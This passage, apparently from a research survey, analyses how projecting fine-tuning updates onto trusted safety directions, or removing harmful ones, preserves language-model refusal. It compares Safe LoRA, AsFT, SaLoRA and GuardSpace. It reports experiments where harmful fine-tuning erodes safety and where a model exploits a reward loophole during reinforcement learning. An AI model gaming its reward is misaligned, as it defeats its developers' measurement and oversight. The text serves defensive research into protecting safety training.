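Estimation errors affect restriction and removal differently. Restriction turns x into P̂_T x, whose truly forbidden component is P_F P̂_T x. With the true T, this component would have at most cos θ₁ times the length of x, where θ₁ is the smallest angle between the true T and F. Using the estimate adds at most e_T, so restriction lets through a forbidden component of relative size at most

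cos θ₁ + e_T.

Removing the estimated forbidden directions from an update x leaves the forbidden component P_F(x − P̂_F x) = P_F(P_F − P̂_F)x. Its size relative to x is at most e_F, whatever the angle between T and F. With a true smallest angle of 80 degrees and the errors above, the relative size of the remaining forbidden component is at most 0.22 for restriction and 0.10 for removal.

But the limit for removal depends on finding every harmful direction. If the estimate of F has too few dimensions, at least one direction in the true F is perpendicular to the whole estimate, and removal lets that direction through in full. Restriction lets through only its component in the estimated T.

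In the first section's example, removal kept the unclassified third component, 6, of the update (3, 2, 6). If the third axis turns out to be harmful, removal leaves that whole component in the update. If the estimate of T, which should be the first axis, tilts towards the third axis by an angle whose sine is 0.1, restriction leaves about (3.57, 0, 0.36).

The opposite happens with useful learning:

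| Error | Restriction | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden movement that gets through | at most cos θ₁ + e_T | at most e_F |
| Harmful direction missing from F | only its overlap with the estimated T gets through | passes in full |
| Trusted movement lost | at most e_T | at most cos θ₁ + e_F |
| Useful direction missing from T | lost, except its overlap with the estimated T | kept, except its overlap with the estimated F |

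*Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) shows that when LoRA updates are meant to avoid certain directions, the extra leaked energy grows at most with the square of the subspace error. This is consistent with a leak whose length grows in proportion to e_F. Among its recommendations for keeping the leak small, the paper includes projecting again after every step. Repeating the projection can correct drift during training, but it doesn't make the estimated subspace more accurate.

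*When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026) gives a similar result for a linear model with a penalty on sensitivity to unwanted changes in its inputs. If the penalty misses even one direction of change, the model remains somewhat sensitive to changes in that direction, however strong the penalty is.

### Choosing the rank

Increasing the rank, or number of directions kept, therefore carries a different risk for each subspace. An extra direction in T gives the update more freedom to do harm, while an extra direction in F mainly blocks learning, so a cautious developer would keep T small and make F large.

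One common way to choose the rank is the energy rule from the second section. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule to judge the size of a misalignment subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues instead set the rank of their projections as a fraction of the matrix's size, from 1% to 99%. Neither rule checks for a gap at the cut-off.

Suppose that the singular values are 10, 6, 5.9 and 1, and that ‖E‖ is 0.5. A rule that asks for 75% of the energy would keep two directions:

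| Rank | Energy kept | Gap at the cut-off | Limit on the sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 4 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.1 | none |
| 3 | 99% | 4.9 | 0.11 |

The limits come from Wedin's theorem, with the estimated singular value replaced by its largest possible value. The estimated subspace is stable at ranks one and three, but at rank two its second direction could be almost any mixture of two directions with nearly equal singular values.

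*When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) shows this pattern in a comparison of real data with synthetic data from a generative model. The subspace angle was 0.07 for the leading direction, well within the predicted limit of 0.18. It rose to 0.41, 0.48 and 1.00 for two, three and five directions, as the gaps shrank. The dataset had few samples relative to its dimension, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

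Deng and colleagues compared ranks of 1, 5 and 10 in reinforcement learning. With rank 1, the model did not begin to exploit the reward on a large scale within 400 steps. With ranks 5 and 10, it began at about step 200. The peak true reward rose slightly with rank, from 0.522 to 0.530 and 0.541. These results fit a trade-off between protection and freedom to learn, but changing the rank also changes their singular-value weights as well as the subspace. They also found that weaker directions were less consistent between checkpoints, though this could partly reflect real rotation during training. They leave the question of how to choose the rank systematically to future work.

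Even a perfect count of the real directions would not always give the best rank. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (2026) shows that the rank with the smallest overall subspace error can be lower than the number of detectable directions, because a weak direction may add more noise than signal. Minimizing this error is a sensible way to choose the rank of T, but it could be dangerous for F because missing a harmful direction counts as no worse than including an unnecessary one.

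### Estimating the error by splitting and resampling

Researchers don't know A, so they cannot calculate E directly. They can instead split the data into two independent halves and estimate the subspace from each. According to *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, directions that reflect a strong enough signal stay aligned across the halves, while noise directions become nearly perpendicular as the dimension grows. However, each half has fewer observations, which weakens the measured alignment.

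If the largest angle between the subspaces estimated from the two halves of the data has sine s, at least one of those estimates must have an error of s/2 or more. When the errors are small and independent, s/2 is also a rough estimate of the error for the full dataset, because the two estimates differ by about √2 times the error of one half, and using all the data divides that error by about √2.

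**Bootstrapping** avoids the split. Researchers draw many samples from the original data with replacement, estimate the subspace from each, and look at how much the estimates vary. *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error* (2025) uses this to obtain a distribution of subspaces. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) applies it to a subspace for steering a language model and reports a stability score equal to 1 minus the average sine of the principal angles between the resampled subspaces and a reference.

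An average score can hide the largest error, which matters most. If nine directions of a ten-dimensional subspace are estimated perfectly and one is completely wrong in every resample, the average score is 0.9, but the largest sine is 1. To estimate e_T or e_F, researchers should record the largest angle in each resample and report a high percentile of those angles.

Bootstrapping also needs enough data. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* reports that it broke down on the dataset with few samples and suggests about five samples per dimension. For 4,096 dimensions that would be 20,480, close to the 20,000 that *DNAlign* uses. Resampling also cannot find a harmful direction that is absent from the data.

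Varying the type of data as well as the sample therefore helps. Given the overlap between Nadaf's subject areas, removing one area's persona subspace would leave a typical vector from another's with about 49% of its energy. A shared eight-dimensional core built from all four areas captured 89% to 94% of each one, so removing it would leave only 6% to 11%. A fifth area might fit less well, since the core was built to fit these four.

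Rajput tested whether such error estimates can predict when removal will help, using a trust ratio that divides an estimate of ‖E‖ by the gap. In the experiments on real data, the estimate is the smaller of a split-sample difference and the value of a theoretical formula. Rajput estimated the directions in which irrelevant changes, such as rotating a picture, move the data, and removed those directions before training a classifier. Removal improved accuracy in all six comparisons on images of clothing and in three of four on office objects, but reduced it in all six on data from motion sensors.

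A rule that weakened or skipped the removal when the trust ratio was high did better than full removal in all six sensor comparisons, but better than no removal in only three. Rajput attributes the damage from removal to overlap between the irrelevant directions and the useful ones, which a perfect estimate would not have fixed. The rule's thresholds on real data were 1 and 8, and the theory applies only below 0.5, so the rule's success is an empirical result.

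### Why worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic

The classical bounds hold for every possible error, including the most damaging one. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that a general form of the theorem requires an eigenvalue gap about 157 times the noise to guarantee that the sine of the angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most 0.01. Few estimated subspaces are likely to meet that condition.

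In high dimensions, the estimate of ‖E‖ can be too large to be useful. Rajput gives a standard formula in which the error grows roughly with √(d/n) for d dimensions and n samples. With 4,096 dimensions, 20,000 samples and the constant that Rajput calibrated on synthetic data, the formula gives an ‖E‖ of about a third of the largest eigenvalue. The bound would give a guarantee only if the gap were more than two-thirds of that eigenvalue. On features from an image network, the trust ratio based on this formula was 5 to 10 times the practical one, and would have ruled out removal even where removal helped.

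Random errors usually do much less damage, because they mostly cancel along any particular direction. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has two real directions, with singular values of 10 and 9.5, and independent noise with an operator norm of 1. The gap is only 0.5, so Wedin's theorem gives no guarantee about the leading direction. But the noise between the two real directions is typically about 1/128. To first order, the estimated leading direction tilts towards the second direction with a sine of about 0.011 and towards all the others combined with a sine of about 0.05, so it is off by about 3 degrees.

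Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, proves a bound of this kind for Gaussian noise on a low-rank matrix. The bound divides the full noise ‖E‖ by the singular value and only a much smaller term by the gap. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) describes this improvement as replacing the noise-to-gap ratio with a noise-to-signal ratio.

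Tran and Vu obtain a similar result without assuming that the noise is Gaussian or even random. Their bound depends on how strongly E connects the leading eigenvectors, the same quantity as in the one-line argument above, but it includes a constant of 24. If the leading eigenvalue is 100 times the noise and the gap is 4 times the noise, the new bound is above 1, while the classical theorem gives 0.33. If the leading eigenvalue is 10,000 times the noise, the part of the new bound that depends on signal strength falls to 0.02. For moderate signals, the result is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it.

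*Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) bounds the error separately for the input and output sides, which can also give tighter bounds. *An exact $\sin\Theta$ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) gives a random-noise example in which each side's bound grows with the square root of that side's dimension. For a layer with 4,096 outputs and 16,384 inputs, the bound for the output directions would be half the bound for the input directions, whereas Wedin's theorem gives the larger bound for both.

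Errors in neural networks may not be independent or equally large everywhere, so these sharper bounds can be too optimistic. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise*, show that if some rows of a matrix are noisier than others, the leading directions can shift systematically. Although the noise averages to zero, its square does not, which can mix the directions inside the estimated subspace with real directions that the chosen rank leaves out. The shift disappears if the estimate keeps every real direction or if all rows are equally noisy. Choosing too low a rank can therefore distort the directions that are kept, as well as dropping the others.

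No bound can help when the noise is stronger than the signal. Tran and Vu cite a result that with Gaussian noise this strong, the leading estimated direction is completely random. Restricting an update to such a direction would keep an arbitrary part of the update, and removing the direction would leave nearly all of the harm in place.

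## Why do some safety methods keep the directions that others remove?

Several methods for keeping a model safe during training start by finding directions connected with safety, but then apply opposite rules. Some restrict the training update to those directions, while others remove those directions from the update. Even a perfect estimate of the directions is useful only if researchers know which rule to apply.

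*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of the first rule. It fine-tunes with LoRA as usual and then projects the update onto the alignment delta. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same delta during training, with a penalty on movement perpendicular to it. Trusted-direction gradient alignment, from Deng and colleagues, keeps only the part of each reinforcement-learning gradient that lies along directions from a short clean run.

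Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, instead find the output directions most active when a model refuses harmful prompts, and delete those directions from the LoRA update. Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, deletes the input directions that harmful prompts use.

| Method | Data that define the subspace | Side | Rank | Rule for these directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Chat model's weights minus base model's weights | output | no set limit | keep |
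| AsFT | The same weight difference | output | no set limit | keep, by penalising the rest |
| Trusted-direction gradient alignment | Weight change from a few clean training steps | output | 1, 5 or 10 | keep |
| SaLoRA | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with safe responses | output | 32 | remove |
| GuardSpace | Layer inputs on 520 harmful prompts | input | every direction the prompts use | remove |

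The directions in the top three rows are trusted, and those in the bottom two are protected. Zhang and colleagues describe GuardSpace as confining updates to a null space, which by the agreement theorem is the same as removing the null space's complement.

### Projecting onto the alignment delta

Hsu and colleagues compute the alignment delta, V, for each weight matrix. It contains every change that turned the base model into a chat model, including both refusal and the ability to follow instructions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who build their own method on the same delta, call it only a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with unrelated learning.

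Safe LoRA computes a matrix C from V and multiplies each update X by C on the output side. It replaces X with CX only in layers where the cosine similarity between X and CX is below a threshold. If C is a projector, the inner product of X and CX is ‖CX‖², so the similarity is ‖CX‖/‖X‖, the square root of the share of X's energy that C keeps. The threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for a dialogue-summary task would then select only layers where the projection removes more than about 88% of the update's energy.

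In a harsher test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected every LoRA layer. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). MT-Bench scores conversational ability from 1 to 10.

| Model | Harmfulness | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.058 | 6.31 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| With Safe LoRA, exact formula | 1.18 | 5.96 |
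| With Safe LoRA, fast formula | 1.055 | 6.34 |

Both formulas restored nearly all of the model's safety. But the algebra makes it doubtful that V's directions were the reason.

### When the exact formula does nothing

The exact formula is C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the standard projector onto the span of V's columns when those columns are independent. Safe LoRA acts on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. In Llama-2-7B, these have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If such a V has an inverse, then (VᵀV)⁻¹ = V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and

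C = V V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I.

The columns span the whole output space, so every update already lies in the trusted subspace. CX would equal X in every layer, and the harmfulness score would stay at 4.66.

The score fell to 1.18, so the matrix in the experiment was evidently not the identity, possibly because V did not have full rank. In that case, VᵀV would have no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, would give a true projector onto a smaller subspace. Pseudoinverse software normally treats very small singular values as zero, so its default cut-off may have determined the rank.

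Rounding error is another possibility. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random noise typically has a condition number above 10,000, and forming VᵀV squares this to above 10⁸. Single-precision arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, cannot reliably invert such a matrix. But the errors would mostly affect V's weakest directions and leave C close to the identity elsewhere, so they probably would not remove the harm. Forming VᵀV in a 16-bit format could cause much larger errors.

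V's singular values and the code that computed the inverse would show which explanation is right, but Hsu and colleagues discuss neither when they introduce the formula. The experiment shows that the procedure restored safety, but it is therefore weak evidence that updates within the span of V are safe.

Other matrix shapes have related problems. In Llama-3-8B, which Hsu and colleagues also tested, the value matrices have 1,024 outputs and 4,096 inputs, so VᵀV can never have an inverse. A pseudoinverse would again make C the identity if V's rows are independent. To get a useful projector, a developer would have to choose a rank, as Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do.

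### The fast formula may mainly shrink the update

Computing the exact C took 2.17 seconds, so Hsu and colleagues also introduced a version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, that took 0.0086 seconds. Their main results use this version.

Let pᵢ be the share of V's energy in its i-th singular direction. The fast formula multiplies the update's component along the matching output direction by pᵢ‖V‖_F, while a projector multiplies it by 1 or 0. Doubling V doubles C, even though V's directions stay the same.

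For example, let V have 2 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the update be (3, 4):

| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | (3, 4) |
| Fast formula | (6, 0.0002) |
| Projector onto V's leading direction | (3, 0) |

The exact formula treats both directions as fully trusted, although the second holds only 0.0025% of V's energy. The fast formula doubles the first component and almost deletes the second.

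In a real model, most of the factors are probably far below 1. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 delta have a typical size of 0.001. Then ‖V‖_F is about 4.1. Since the shares pᵢ add up to 1, the 4,096 factors add up to 4.1 and average 0.001. Even a direction with 1% of V's energy has a factor of only 0.04. With a delta like this, Safe LoRA would nearly erase the update in every layer it projects.

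The reported results fit this explanation. With the fast version, the harmfulness and MT-Bench scores were both within 0.03 of the original model's, and the model answered the same share of harmful requests, 3.03%. The model had nothing useful to learn from the 100 harmful examples, so discarding the whole update would have been close to ideal.

The dialogue-summary test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones, so the training updates contained something useful to preserve. Hsu and colleagues projected only seven of 64 LoRA layers. The harmfulness score fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Deleting the updates in those seven layers might have worked about as well.

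They also built V by subtracting the weights of a model they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples, instead of the base model's weights. The span of this V contains the directions of harmful training, so keeping it should preserve some of the harm. Yet the harmfulness scores were extremely close to those with the usual V. Shrinkage would easily explain this, but another possible explanation is that two harmful training runs use different directions.

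A simple control would be to multiply each selected update by a single number, so that it becomes as short as the projected one but keeps its direction. If safety returned to the same extent, V's directions would not be responsible. The method's success also varies between models. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that it prevented most of the damage on Gemma-3-4B but none on Llama-3.2-3B.

### Penalising everything perpendicular to the delta

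AsFT adds a penalty on the size of (I − C)X to the training loss and computes C with the exact formula. If V is square and invertible, I − C is zero, so the penalty is zero too.

The formula works as intended if V is flattened into one long column, because C is then a true projector onto a single line in the space of all matrices. But hardly any of an update lies along that line. Yang and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random directions, which means the line captures only about 0.007% of a random direction's squared length. Penalizing the other 99.993% is almost the same as penalizing the length of the whole update.

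AsFT did reduce harm. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on AGNEWS, a news-classification dataset, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Averaged over five dataset sizes, ordinary fine-tuning gave 14.8% unsafe answers and 84.1% accuracy, Safe LoRA gave 6.2% and 81.5%, and AsFT gave 3.2% and 84.5%. A penalty on the update's length could have this effect if learning the task needs a shorter update than learning from the harmful examples does.

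One experiment tested whether the direction matters by penalising movement along the alignment direction instead. Harm stayed high at every penalty strength. However, if the alignment direction is a single line, this penalty affects almost none of the update, so nearly any line would give the same result. Repeating the original method with a random line in place of the alignment direction would be a better test.

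Yang and colleagues also treat the perpendicular directions as harmful because updates from harmful training had an average cosine of 0.00063 with the alignment direction, less than a tenth of the value for random directions. But those cosines correspond to angles of 89.96 degrees for the harmful updates and 89.51 degrees for random directions, so both are almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction. That is normal in a space of millions of dimensions, so it is weak evidence of harm.

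The other reason is how far they could move a model before it became unsafe. The figures are relative perturbation lengths:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along a harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This suggests that the alignment direction is relatively safe, but it doesn't show that every perpendicular direction is dangerous, because the harmful direction came from training on harmful data. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models also stay safe under moderate perturbations in random directions, nearly all of which are perpendicular to the delta.

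### Trusted directions in reinforcement learning

Deng and colleagues take their trusted directions from clean supervised training, so they represent progress on the task rather than safety training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Training method | True reward after one epoch | After two epochs |
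|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation discourages large or unstable gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation looks for solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. Neither confines the update to a subspace. Deng and colleagues did not test random subspaces of the same rank, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using clean directions and how much from using very few.

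That matters most at rank 1, where the rule lets each matrix learn along only one output direction, though many of this model's matrices have 2,048 outputs. The true reward barely changed between the first and second epochs, which is consistent with the method blocking the shortcut but also with it mostly slowing learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505 before the model exploited the loophole, then later collapsed to zero. Even a model that learned little could compare well with that.

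The case for keeping clean directions rests partly on how much the leading output direction changed between steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the cosine similarity between the directions at those two steps was about 0.8, averaged over layers. In a run with reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The direction therefore changed more in the run with reward hacking, but a model that starts learning something different would probably change direction anyway, so the measurement does not establish that staying on the old direction prevents hacking.

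Above rank 1, the operator is not a projector either, because it weights the directions using their singular values. With ten directions, the average weight is only 0.1. If the optimiser was Adam, this shrinkage would mostly cancel, as it does with partial removal. Shrinkage is therefore a less likely explanation here than for Safe LoRA, and the small number of directions is the main alternative to rule out.

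### Protecting the features of refusal

Li and colleagues started by training linear probes on Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless ones. After LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in each layer. Cao and colleagues found that their probe still separated the two kinds of request after fine-tuning, but the probes used different inputs, since Li and colleagues averaged activations over the prompt and the response.

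To protect these features, SaLoRA collects the layer outputs WX_h, where the columns of X_h are the layer's inputs on several hundred harmful prompts with safe responses. It takes the 32 leading output-side singular vectors of WX_h as the columns of U and replaces the LoRA update BA with (I − UUᵀ)BA. The matrix I − UUᵀ is a true projector, whatever the shape or condition of W.

The models then trained on Alpaca, which has no deliberately harmful examples. With rank-16 adapters, a safety classifier marked these shares of answers to harmful prompts as unsafe:

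| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

Mistral ended up safer than before fine-tuning, which protection alone would not explain. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety features may have become stronger as fine-tuning weakened other features.

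SaLoRA also starts its adapters from values that suit the new task. With an ordinary LoRA start, it did worse than LoRA on common-sense questions, so removing the 32 directions hinders learning, and the better starting point has to make up for that.

The method fixes a layer's output along the protected direction, but fine-tuning can still change the output in other directions. Suppose a layer outputs (5, 0, 0) on a harmful prompt and the first axis is protected. A fine-tuning update can still add (0, 3, 0), which makes the output (5, 3, 0). The protected component is still 5, but language models rescale activations between layers. After rescaling to unit length, the protected component is 0.86, compared with 1 before the update.

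GuardSpace avoids this by working on the input side. Its projector P deletes every input direction that the harmful prompts use, so BAPx = 0 for any input x from those prompts. The first layer then gives the same output as before, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the model, and the model's behaviour on the prompts that define P cannot change.

Even if the 520 prompts had only eight tokens each, they would supply 4,160 input vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. These would normally use every direction, leaving P = 0 and nothing to train. Since the adapters did learn, the method must use an approximate cut-off that treats some small eigenvalues as zero. With too few prompts, directions that matter can look unused. The share of unsafe answers was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220.

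Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with 10% unsafe examples. The share of unsafe answers was 3.6% with GuardSpace, 14.4% with AsFT, 36.0% with Safe LoRA and 56.0% with ordinary LoRA. GuardSpace also had the highest accuracy on the mathematics problems, at 28.0%, compared with 26.0% for AsFT.

The figures for the other three methods match those of Yang and colleagues to the last digit, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. GuardSpace also used larger adapters, built from 128 singular directions, while the AsFT adapters had rank 8. The comparison with AsFT therefore doesn't isolate the difference between removing directions and keeping them.

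GuardSpace's own ablation is more informative. With the same adapters and starting point but no projector, 52.0% of answers were unsafe. With the projector but an ordinary LoRA start, 5.2% were. The projector evidently accounts for most of the reduction, and since accuracy was almost the same with and without it (28.0% and 28.6%), it didn't make answers safer by stopping the model from learning.

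The protected directions may not be specific to harm. Three different prompt collections gave broadly similar results. The directions that dominate activations on harmful prompts may also dominate on ordinary text, and so may the 32 directions in SaLoRA. Building the projector from harmless prompts instead would show whether it matters to protect refusal specifically or only to protect common directions.

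### Sign, magnitude and curvature

Whether a safety-related direction is a good place to move depends on how harm changes along it. Let h(t) be a harm score after moving a distance t from the safety-trained model along a direction of length one. For small t,

h(t) ≈ h(0) + gt + ½ct²,

where g is the slope and c is the curvature.

The slope g determines whether the sign of an update matters. If t is positive in the direction of safety training and g is negative, a small step forwards makes the model safer and a step backwards makes it less safe. A projector onto the span of V keeps both steps, even the update −V, which returns the model to its base weights. Keeping the delta's directions is therefore safe only if fine-tuning does not move far backwards along them.

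*Lox* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-rank extrapolation, which moves a model further along the leading directions of its safety training, makes its safety more robust to fine-tuning. This gives some reason to trust forward movement along those directions, but not backward movement.

Removal blocks movement both ways along the protected directions, so it needs no assumption about sign, but it also prevents any further improvement along them.

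The size of an update matters even when its sign is favourable. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, safety eventually failed along the alignment direction too, though much later than along the harmful one. Neither a true projector onto T nor the AsFT penalty limits how far an update can move within T. SaLoRA and GuardSpace likewise don't limit movement outside their protected subspaces. For GuardSpace, this is harmless on the prompts that define P, but it could matter for new prompts that also involve other directions.

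The two groups of methods differ mainly in how they treat curvature. If the safety-trained model is at a minimum of the harm score, g is zero and only the curvature c matters. Keeping a direction then makes sense if c is small, and removing it makes sense if c is large. Springer and colleagues protect high-curvature directions, defining their sensitive subspace by the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix.

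The tolerances in the previous table give a rough idea of the difference in curvature. If harm grew with the square of the distance, a direction that tolerates 13 times as much movement would have 1/169 of the curvature, and Gemma-2's ratio of 67 would mean about 1/4,500. Harm scores are unlikely to follow a parabola this far, but the alignment direction appears to be much flatter than the harmful one.

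A direction can be flat and still be important for safety. Suppose returning to the base model means moving back a distance of 10 along the delta, which raises the harm score by 2. If the score follows a parabola, the curvature c is 0.04, and moving back by 1 raises the score by only 0.02. Short movements along the delta would then be safe, even though the full movement would undo the safety training.

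The two rules would be compatible if refusal features depended on steep directions perpendicular to the delta. They conflict only where the two subspaces overlap.

The directions SaLoRA protects are likely to overlap with the output directions of the delta V. On harmful prompts, a layer's output is the base model's output plus VX_h, and every column of VX_h lies in the span of V. The features that SaLoRA protects therefore include some of the delta's effects. The principal angles between SaLoRA's 32 directions and the 32 leading output directions of V would measure the conflict directly. In 4,096 dimensions, two random 32-dimensional subspaces would have an average mode subspace overlap of 0.8%.

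### Experiments that could separate the two views

Existing comparisons do not consistently favour either rule. On GSM8K, GuardSpace, which removes directions, beat AsFT, which keeps them, by about 11 percentage points. But Yang and colleagues also tried a version of AsFT for when the base model is unavailable. It uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers fine-tuning towards their orthogonal complement. On AGNEWS, an average of 9.0% of this version's answers were unsafe, against 3.2% for the version that keeps the alignment direction, and the two had almost the same accuracy.

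These results are consistent with the effects of missing directions described in the previous section. GuardSpace blocks every input direction that its prompts use, so it is less likely to leave a harmful direction open. How much of the space a method blocks may matter more than whether it keeps or removes the directions it finds.

Researchers could test whether the delta is safe to move along or fragile by adding small positive and negative multiples of V's leading directions to a chat model and measuring refusal each time. If the delta is safe, refusal should hold for forward steps and short backward ones. If it is fragile, refusal should fall quickly in at least one direction, and faster than with random steps of the same length.

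Fisher information on refusals could provide the curvature without training a model for every direction. The useful comparison is among the leading directions of V, SaLoRA's protected directions, and random directions on the same side of the matrix.

Researchers could test the methods' central assumption more directly by splitting a harmful fine-tuning update into one part inside the delta's subspace and one part outside it. They could rescale both parts to the same length, add each separately to the chat model and measure harm, then repeat this with random subspaces of the same rank. If the delta is safe, the part inside its subspace should do less harm than an equally long part in a random subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues have run similar experiments.

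## What do overlap studies of fine-tuned models find?

Ponkshe and colleagues split fine-tuning updates in nearly this way on five models. The part of a harmful update inside the alignment delta's leading directions did more harm than a part inside random directions. They also removed the same leading directions from updates, so they tested both restricting updates to a set of directions and removing that set.

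### The same directions, kept and removed

The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B). For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues took the leading output-side directions of the alignment delta. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each chat model on three datasets, one at a time:

- **Useful:** 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA.
- **Harmful:** 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels.
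- **Contaminated:** a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers.

After training, they added back to the chat model either the part of the update inside the subspace or the part outside it. One control used randomly chosen singular directions of the delta instead of the leading ones, and the other used the leading directions of a random matrix. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

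Harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part of the update in the leading quarter of the alignment directions gave 2.34, or 36% of the increase. A quarter of the directions from a random matrix gave 1.91, or 10%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Harm kept, alignment directions | Harm kept, random | Accuracy gain kept, alignment directions | Accuracy gain kept, random |
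|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. They describe these as directions in which any update has a large effect on behaviour. In their figures, the amplification seems stronger for harm, which averages 38% against 13% for a random subspace, than for accuracy, where the gain averages 29% against 20%. But the accuracy figures are based on differences of a few percentage points and have no error bars, so the asymmetry is uncertain. Either way, the alignment delta looks like a poor trusted subspace, which weakens the case for Safe LoRA and AsFT.

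The asymmetry mostly disappeared with the contaminated data. In Llama-2-7B, the leading quarter and the random quarter both gave a harmfulness of 1.91 and an accuracy of 23%. Qwen-2.5-7B was an exception, with a harmfulness of 1.55 for the leading quarter and 1.40 for the random quarter, though accuracy was 75% for both.

Removing the leading directions from the contaminated update did not separate harm from usefulness either. Accuracy fell faster than with random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. These results come from graphs. The text also cites a table, but it evidently reports the effect of keeping directions, since its caption says so and its values rise with rank.

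Several checks support the general pattern. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed in the two models Ponkshe and colleagues checked, and the models rarely refused harmless requests. Neither general damage nor excessive refusal therefore explains the results. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, revealed no layer where safety could be separated from learning.

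They also tried to isolate safety from instruction-following by training base models only on safe BeaverTails answers. The pattern was similar, but this is a weaker test because the training hardly made the models safe. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score was 3.54 after this training, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the ordinary chat model.

### What linear energy means for coverage

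The share of an update's energy inside the subspace rose about linearly with rank, at much the same rate for the alignment directions and both controls, and for useful and harmful updates. In a square matrix, 1% of the directions therefore hold about 1% of the energy, whichever of these subspaces they come from.

This has a direct consequence for the two rules. Let a and b be the shares of an update's energy in T and F. The squared relative difference between restriction and removal is 1 minus the squared length of P_T x − P_F x, for an update of length 1. That vector is no longer than √a + √b, so the relative difference is at least

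√(1 − (√a + √b)²).

If T and F are perpendicular, it is exactly √(1 − a − b). With linear energy, a and b are simply the fractions of the dimensions in T and F:

| Share of dimensions in each of T and F | Difference if perpendicular | Minimum difference at any angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 89% | 77% |
| 25% | 71% | no guarantee |
| 49.5% | 10% | no guarantee |

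For a matrix with 4,096 outputs, the first row means about 41 trusted and 41 forbidden directions, more than most of the methods in the previous section use. With so few directions, keeping only the trusted ones and removing the forbidden ones cannot give similar results on an update with linear energy. If the two subspaces are perpendicular, they would together have to fill 99% of the space to bring the difference down to 10%, so F would be nearly the whole complement of T.

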